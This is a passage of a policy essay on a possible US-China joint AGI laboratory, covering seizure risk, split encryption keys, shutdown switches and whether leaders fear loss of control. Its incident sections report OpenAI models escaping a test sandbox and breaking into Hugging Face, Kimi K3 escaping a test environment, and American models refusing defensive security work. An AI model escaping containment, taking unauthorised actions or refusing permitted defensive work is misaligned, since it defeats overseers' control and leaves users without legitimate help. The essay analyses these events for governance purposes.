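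A secret site would threaten a large joint laboratory less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each is roughly equal to an H100, a laboratory with 15 per cent of them would have 30 times as many as a hidden site of 100,000, and the hidden site would be about ten months behind at g = 50. However, they also estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner. A programme that gathered all of those would be only three or four months behind, though hiding that many in one place would be extremely difficult.

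Research needs far fewer chips than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to discover about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. Inspectors have no reliable way to find clusters that small, so a state could work on better methods at home, keep them from the joint laboratory and use them if it left the project. The state would still need many more chips to test whether the methods worked at full scale.

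Researchers are easier to count than chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI, and proposes interviewing those most likely to work on a secret project. A joint laboratory would make missing researchers easier to notice, because a government that sent few of its best-known researchers would have to explain where the rest were working. Tracking researchers will become a less useful check as AI systems take over more of the research.

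## Where the joint laboratory's computers would stand, and the risk of seizure

A secret national programme can use only the chips and people its government held back from the joint project. The host state, the country where the joint project's data centres stand, could seize the project itself. Its police and army control the roads to them, and its government decides which foreigners may enter.

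Early on, a host would gain little by expelling its partners, because it would get only a half-trained model and lose their money and engineers. Near the end, it would get a finished model and might no longer need them. The partners could impose sanctions, restart their own programmes from well behind or go to war, but these responses would be less likely to work against a host with a large military advantage. This is the commitment problem again, with the added difficulty that one side controls the site.

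Suppose the project in the earlier example succeeds and there are 100 points to divide. A host that throws its partner out gets 90, like the winner of a race, and the partner gets 10. If the host's agreed share was 72, it gains 18 points by cheating. With an even split it gains 40, and with a share of 28 it gains 62. The state with the larger share would therefore be less tempted to cheat as host, but that is the leading state, which the trailing state already has to trust on everything else.

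A government could seize the project through legal powers rather than force. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might take control of domestic AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute how far these powers would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If they did work, a president could probably use them on an American company running a joint data centre in Texas.

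### Three partners that lost access

France and several other countries set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant on French soil. In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the project, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output, but Iran never received any.

Iran's revolutionary government told Eurodif in June 1979 that it would not honour its commitments, and that October the French side got a court to freeze the loan, according to a French senator's report (Genton, 1980, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). A settlement in 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that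 Iran still held its stake through a Franco-Iranian company, with no right to uranium or technology. France was also withholding Iran's dividend under UN sanctions.

The episode shows how little a stake is worth when another state controls the plant. It is weaker evidence that a host would rob a loyal partner, because Iran broke the deal first. Iran got its money back and has since used the dispute to argue for enriching uranium at home.

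Genton also writes that France became the host because its Atomic Energy Commission was promoting the project and owned the enrichment process. Belgium and Italy had sites that were as good or better on economic and technical grounds, and Italy offered larger tax breaks. But a site in France made the process easier to keep secret and spared the French the political risk of relying on a foreign plant. American negotiators could make the same arguments for a site in the United States.

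Turkey lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme, the model for Belfield's AI partnership, over a separate arms deal with Russia. It had joined in 2002, planned to buy as many as 100 jets and did 6 to 7 per cent of the industrial work (Newdick 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). In 2019 it took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The White House removed Turkey that July, arguing that Russia would use the system to learn about the jet's advanced capabilities.

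Turkey had paid $1.4 billion, according to TurDef's *Akar*, but its finished F-35s were still in the United States. The US Air Force bought eight of them in 2020, Stars and Stripes reported. On 1 December 2026 Trump said Turkey would get F-35s because it had agreed to give up its Russian S-400s. The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed and that US law forbids the transfer while Turkey has the S-400s. Washington had a genuine security reason for excluding Turkey, a NATO ally, and would have many more for excluding China.

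The Dutch intervention at Nexperia is the closest of these cases to a host seizure, although the owner was a company and the Dutch state did not take the shares. Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions because of a threat to keeping crucial technological knowledge on Dutch and European soil, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Separately, after some of Nexperia's directors complained, an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive and put nearly all the shares under a trustee.

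China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, citing constructive talks with Beijing, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court's measures stayed in place, and the two countries' courts have since worked against each other. In September, China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company. Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports that in November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's business. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

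Each government could control only what was on its own soil. The factories in China gave Beijing enough leverage to get the minister's order suspended within about seven weeks, but not to get the company back.

### What legal immunity covers

States often give international organisations immunity from their courts and officials. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) makes the UN's premises inviolable and its property immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. A treaty could give a joint laboratory the same status.

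Estonia already has a similar arrangement for computers. It keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. Luxembourg's police and soldiers may not enter the server room without Estonian permission. Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then return Estonia's data and equipment.

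Immunity helps against lawsuits and ministerial orders of the kind Wingtech faced. It does not stop force, because the organisation relies on the host's police for protection. Israel seized the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented attack' as Israel demolishes buildings at east Jerusalem HQ* (2026). On 8 January 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote to Israel's prime minister that the compound was inviolable. Israeli bulldozers were demolishing buildings there 12 days later, when Guterres issued a statement that mentions the letter, the United Nations' *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah*.

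The Estonian treaty also lets the host presume permission to enter in a fire or another emergency that calls for immediate protective measures. An AI laboratory would need such a clause more than most buildings, since the host's population would be close to any accident. But the host could then claim that the AI was getting out of control, send in its own engineers and leave them there.

### Four possible sites

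| Site | Power | Chips | Exposure to attack | Who could seize what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cheap, and easier to expand than in most allied countries | Most are already there | Low, unless a rival risks war | The US could take everything |
| China | More than twice US generation | Short of the best ones | Low, unless a rival risks war | China could take everything |
| Third country | Often too little for a very large site | All imported | High in some regions | The host, or a great power that leans on it or occupies it |
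| Divided among members | Spread over several grids | Some must move to other members | Each strike stops only part | Each host could take its own chips, and any full copy of the weights |

The United States would be the easiest place to build, but it is also the host that could do the most with stolen model weights, because it has so many chips outside the project. It could copy the weights and run the model elsewhere the same day. China would have fewer spare chips, so as host it would gain most from seizing the hardware, which Washington has spent four years trying to stop it from getting.

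Putting the computers in a third country sounds fairer, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore for their MAGIC consortium. But a laboratory with 15 per cent of the world's AI chips would draw roughly 4 gigawatts, about half of Singapore's peak electricity demand. The Gulf states, by contrast, have plenty of land and cheap energy, and are bidding to become a hub for AI (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*).

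On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that commentators were wrong to declare the region's AI ambitions over. That may be right for ordinary cloud computing, since a company can move its customers to other sites. A joint laboratory would be a much more tempting target, and it could not easily move an unfinished training run.

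Small hosts are also rarely neutral. American forces are based in the Emirates and Bahrain, so Beijing would doubt that either could refuse Washington. Even the Dutch government, while handling Nexperia, was trying to get the company exempted from an American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

Dividing the data centres among the members would leave each with some of the computers if the project broke up, so a trailing state would need less trust in its partner to join. The engineering would be harder, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow this down. Washington would also quickly recognise that building half the data centres in China means sending China half the project's chips.

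In the Forethought proposal, MacAskill divides the data centres among the founders but puts half in the United States, partly so that Washington will agree. To stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI, the founders would hold pieces of the key to the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

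### How to split a key

Encryption makes the weights unreadable without the right key, which is a very long number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to divide such a number among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, lists this method as one option.

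In a small version with three holders, any two can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The project picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the United States the point (1, 10) on that line, China the point (2, 13), and a third country the point (3, 16). The project then destroys its own copy of the line.

Two points determine a line, so the United States and China can work out the key by combining theirs. Between their two points y rises by 3, so at x = 0 it must be 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key. The United States and the third country would get the same answer. With only its own point, the United States could draw countless lines, each giving a different key, such as 2 or 9, and could not tell which line was right. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely to a single holder. To require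 more than two holders, they use a curve instead of a line.

MacAskill would require two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to unlock the weights. The United States would need five partners to do so, and six of the others could do it without the United States. If the United States and China were the only members, requiring both to agree would let either block the project, and requiring only one would let either unlock the weights alone. They would need at least one other key holder, which should be easier to find than a neutral site because holding a key doesn't take spare electricity. But the third holder would have the deciding vote in any dispute, so both sides would try hard to win it over.

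A split key protects weights in storage or in transit between sites. A host that raided a data centre while the model was locked would get the chips and a file it could not use. But the chips need the unlocked weights to run the model. A host that controls the building can then keep the machines on or try to copy the weights from them, and no later vote could undo the copying. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several protections of this kind. A project that trains or runs its model day and night would seldom have the weights locked.

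The partners could instead keep each half of the running model in a different country, so that neither host ever had all of it. To produce each word, the model would then have to send a signal across the Pacific and back, which takes more than a tenth of a second. That delay might be tolerable for a scientific tool but would make training much slower.

### Deterrence or blackmail

A shut-off switch is meant to make seizure pointless. Suppose a host gets 90 from seizing the project if the switch fails, but only 10 if it works. With an agreed share of 72, the host is better off keeping its promise if the switch has at least a 23 per cent chance of working. The required chance rises to 50 per cent with an even split and to about 78 per cent with a share of 28.

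Even the lowest of these figures may be hard to reach. The host's engineers could look for the switch and disconnect it, and the switch would not affect a copy of the weights in another data centre. In a tougher design, the chips would stop unless they regularly received a fresh code from every partner. Storming the building would then help the host little unless it could alter the chips. The chips would need to resist tampering by a government with years to study them. Beijing, which last year accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in a chip, would also want to know who else could send the code.

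The switch would also let any member threaten to stop the project unless the others met its demands. In a two-state project, that threat is less believable than a threat to punish seizure. After a seizure, a partner left with only 10 points would lose little by using the switch, provided the host couldn't retaliate, whereas a partner with 50 points in a working project would lose most of them.

Members with the least at stake are more dangerous, because they could threaten to shut the project down over a trade dispute without risking much of their own investment. Most of MacAskill's founders would own little enough of the project to do this. Giving more governments a shutdown switch also makes a mistaken shutdown more likely. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent chance a year of shutting the project down in error, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 9 per cent a year.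 Requiring two governments to act together would reduce both dangers, but the host would then have fewer partners to bribe or frighten before seizing the computers.

MacAskill concedes in the newsletter version that the United States might not accept the switches, even if allies held them. He mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only that share. Washington would probably find this easier to accept, because no partner could destroy American chips. If a host seized the project and the others destroyed their chips in time, the host would have only its own left. A founder could blackmail the others only by threatening to withdraw its own contribution. However, the chips are replaceable, and Finnveden's alternative offers no protection against a host that has already copied the weights.

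## Whether leaders see loss of control over AI as a shared threat

Neither government would let the other shut down its data centres unless it feared something else more than its rival. Loss of control over AI is the most likely such threat. But leaders will cooperate against it only if they believe that AI could escape human control, that this could happen soon, and that preventing it depends on the rival's caution as well as their own. A president who thinks the danger is decades away can race now and negotiate later. One who thinks it is close but comes only from careless companies at home can regulate those companies and keep the lead.

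Doubt about any of these beliefs quickly reduces the value of cooperating. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader sees a 50 per cent chance that people could lose control of advanced AI, and a 40 per cent chance that, if so, it would happen within ten years. The risk over the decade is then 20 per cent. If half of that risk comes from the rival, a perfectly careful rival would lower the total by ten percentage points. If only a tenth does, the total would fall by just two points, a very small benefit compared with a lead in AI.

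### What American leaders say

In September 2026 several American AI researchers gave the public unusually blunt warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei published a call for a slowdown that weekend.

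On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On a trip to Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible, but wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he thought a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail the country needed.

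His tone softened in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", a remark jacquesthibs used as a title.

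Trump now accepts that something about AI needs managing, but he has not said that people could lose control of it. The "bad elements" might simply be criminals. He would accept guardrails only if they preserved the American lead, so he would presumably reject any that required the United States to share it.

The Trump administration's main safety measure of the autumn was voluntary. On 29 September the White House secured a Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump signed an order the same day giving regulators 60 days to define "Super Intelligence" in law, partly to bring the states' separate AI rules under federal oversight.

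Treasury secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. This comes closer to saying that American safety depends on China, but his conclusion is the opposite of the one drawn by supporters of a joint project. ABC News reported that in mid-September he also called for more American open models to counter Chinese ones. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing Bessent's reasoning about a pause from people in the AI industry, who say America must slow down but can't because China won't. Many of them also admit that they know little about China. A leader can therefore believe that a rival's caution is essential and still race if the rival seems certain to refuse.

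### What Chinese officials have planned for

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control well before the American warnings of September. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces their concern to a September 2024 safety framework drawn up under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. A later expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

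The Chinese government also revised its national emergency plan in early 2025 to cover AI safety. Guidelines issued in May 2026 cover AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

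Xi's formula commits China to so little that almost any government could endorse it, and it does not imply that AI is likely to escape human control. The more detailed rules mostly concern how companies run their products, and none limits how powerful a model they may train. Still, officials probably take loss of control at least somewhat seriously, since they wrote it into two successive frameworks.

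Some senior Chinese scientists describe the danger much as American safety researchers do. Fang Binxing, best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, told a conference on 20 November that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious, according to Guangming Online. He argued that if an agent's goal outweighs its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it. Fang would let AI improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, and use resources but not keep acquiring more on its own.

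In February a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily published the conversation as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The writer Fang Shimin, a critic of the Chinese government, therefore overstated his case when he argued in October that the authorities would not allow a debate like the American one in China. But he has a point about the general mood. He describes a conference at Tsinghua University where an academic promised that China would certainly beat the United States in AI within three to five years.

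### The Qiushi article

On 16 November Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an article signed only "Qing Yuan" on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The author wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and might threaten human survival. The author also wrote that no country could deal with such risks alone.

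Taken literally, this passage comes closer to all three beliefs than anything Trump has said. The author treats escape as possible, already sees early signs of it and thinks countries need each other to prevent it. But the warning about survival is only part of one sentence in a long article, and it comes after passages on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author also gives no date for the explosion.

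jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi carries far more weight than an expert commentary on a regulator's website. Its editors seem comfortable with the passage, because Qiushi's website ran it again, almost word for word, on 27 November.

Others read the article as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. The article does not call for a slowdown, and it says governments should leave industry room to experiment. The cooperation it proposes would start with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are far from joint frontier development. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "burst" of intelligence, without the idea of AI rapidly improving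 itself.

Other articles in the Party press this year support the more cautious reading, because they do not reflect a settled Party view of the danger. In May Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy, wrote about AI in Qiushi mainly as a matter of strategic competition. In June Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party journal Hongqi Wengao that AI is a tool with no will of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people is a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgment.

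The warning about human survival may also have been meant to support a request that Washington lift its chip restrictions. Qiushi published the article three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and its author also attacked unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive groups. The warning could still be sincere, but this context makes it harder to interpret.

The article is good evidence that people near the top of the Party's propaganda system consider extinction from AI a respectable worry, but much weaker evidence that the leadership would give anything up to prevent it. Xi repeating the language about survival would be stronger evidence, and a limit on training in China would be stronger still.

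### How each side blames the other

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News found that each government sees the other as the problem. American officials mostly describe the danger from China as theft and lost leadership, while Chinese officials describe American AI as a threat to their security. The Straits Times reports that state security minister Chen Yixin, in his September article, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

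Blaming a rival for the danger from AI can be mistaken for believing in a shared threat. If Chen fears Mythos because Americans might use it to attack Chinese power stations, better Chinese defences and a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would both address his fear. If he feared that Anthropic might lose control of Mythos, he would have a reason to want American safety research to succeed, and perhaps to contribute to it.

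Smith thinks Americans need to make China "properly scared" of losing control of AI. American companies are badly placed to do this, as Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's September essay showed. Chinese scientists such as Fang Binxing and Zeng Yi are likely to be more persuasive in Beijing.

A failure by a Chinese model might persuade more people than either. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times, so Chinese models, like American ones, can evade controls. Chinese newspapers have reported the American warnings. Cowhig translates a September Global Times story that said three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

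Samm Sacks told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi only had to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI posed risks to both countries, and did not need a formal agreement. They have since more or less done that, in general terms. Neither has publicly said that his own country's safety depends on the other's laboratories making AI safe.

### What earlier shocks changed

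Leaders sometimes change their minds about a danger after a frightening event. The next table compares shocks from the nuclear age with those of 2026.

| Event | What governments did next | Main effect on the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Five months later, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb | Faster race |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement after eight months, but also a Soviet missile build-up | Some cooperation and a faster race |
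| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on reporting accidents after five months | Cooperation |
| Release of Kimi K3, July 2026 | US investigation of Chinese access to chips and threats of sanctions | More rivalry |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Voluntary US commitment and US-China incident channel within about three months | Limited cooperation, with an uncertain link to the event |
| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | Faster move to new encryption | Too early to tell |

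During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Nikita Khrushchev. To save time, he later had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Both leaders had seen during the crisis that a slow message might start a war neither wanted.

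A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials told other countries nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Even then, the great powers exempted their most sensitive technology by keeping the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

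In both cases, the shock made leaders willing to adopt a modest measure that people had already worked on. Arms control experts had suggested a direct line years before the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on reporting accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other, but they kept building weapons and reactors separately rather than pooling the work.

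### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The closest thing to an AI accident in 2026 came in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Zhong Yan, writing on Qiushi's website, OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so researchers had loosened the models' safety limits but kept them off the open internet. The models exploited a flaw to get online, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

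*Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own security team contained the attack by rogue OpenAI models, then used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, to investigate it. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, is therefore only partly right in crediting GLM-5.2 with containing the attack. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) explains that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because leading American ones refused the work, as they could not tell a defender from an attacker.

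OpenAI called the breach unprecedented, paused some of its testing and added safeguards, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The breach may have been more serious than the company first suggested. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that agents had started to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and that findings published in August were much worse than the first announcements. They campaign against building superintelligence, so they have reason to stress such findings, but they also cite an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

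It is hard to show that the intrusion changed policy. The White House obtained its voluntary commitment about ten weeks later, but by then it also had to respond to the researchers' warnings. The US-China incident channel is the closest equivalent to the hotline, but the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue in May. At most, the intrusion probably made it easier to agree on the channel.

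People in both countries used the intrusion to support what they already thought. Officials in Washington kept debating limits on Chinese models. According to *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026), some Americans feared that tight guardrails on cybersecurity work would drive customers to Chinese rivals, which is an argument for loosening safeguards after an accident. Zhong blamed an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) concluded that open technology and cooperation worked better than barriers, as their government had been arguing since 2023.

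Wei (2026) also argued in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that countries must cooperate on AI risk. The incident is a reasonable example, since an American company used a Chinese model to deal with an American accident. But nobody died, and OpenAI said no customer data had leaked. Most people could ignore what happened at Hugging Face, unlike the Chernobyl accident, which spread radiation over much of Europe.

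### The cryptography findings

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them separately, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public and believed the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

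The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record reports that Washington also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. It is unclear whether American officials warned Beijing.

The models here did what researchers wanted and did it better than expected, so the findings may increase fear of AI without increasing fear of losing control over it. They also give the two governments conflicting incentives. Chinese and American banks rely on much of the same cryptography, and both countries would be safer if everyone replaced the weak parts quickly. But an intelligence agency that knew the method could read messages that others still thought were secure, and warning a rival would shorten that advantage.

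This is a harder case for the new incident channel than a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because American officials could fairly argue that a laboratory discovery is not an incident. If they used the channel to warn Beijing anyway, they would be putting a common danger ahead of an intelligence advantage, and a joint project would require them to make that choice constantly.

### When alarm makes states race harder

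Unlike a frightening accident, a frightening capability can lead rivals to race instead of cooperate. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American leaders already knew how destructive such weapons were. A committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work anyway because he feared the Soviet Union would get one first. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device of its own in 1953.

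The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but also to a Soviet missile build-up. Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down because they were weaker, and a senior Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that it would not happen again. The Soviet Union had fewer than 100 intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

The 2026 events fit this pattern fairly well. Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it was capable, and Chen responded to Mythos by calling for stronger Chinese AI security. The Hugging Face intrusion was ambiguous, because the models escaped their makers' control and in doing so showed hacking ability that any intelligence service would want. An official could reasonably conclude from it either that AI needs more control or that the country with the best agents will win the next conflict.

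A higher risk of losing control of AI makes a deal more likely only if leaders believe the race itself causes that risk. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that losing the race is the main danger, as does the promise at Tsinghua that China will overtake the United States.

An accident is therefore more likely to favour cooperation if it gives neither side an advantage, harms people in both countries and happens to a developer that both governments regard as competent. Even then, leaders might respond with something as small as a hotline. They could also run out of time, because a self-improving AI might leave them only days to negotiate, whereas the governments of 1963 and 1986 had months.

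Some preparation is possible without a disaster. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the American research institute RAND advises Washington to keep its options open by funding tools now that could verify an agreement, along with emergency plans that officials could use in a crisis. RAND's stated aim is to secure an American advantage as well as human survival, so even a government that intended to race could follow the advice. Scholars at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), CISS, the Tsinghua centre involved, repeated its call for the two countries to work together. If a serious accident frightened both leaderships, they would probably turn first to proposals that researchers like these had already drafted, but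 nobody in either government is known to have drafted a plan for a joint project.
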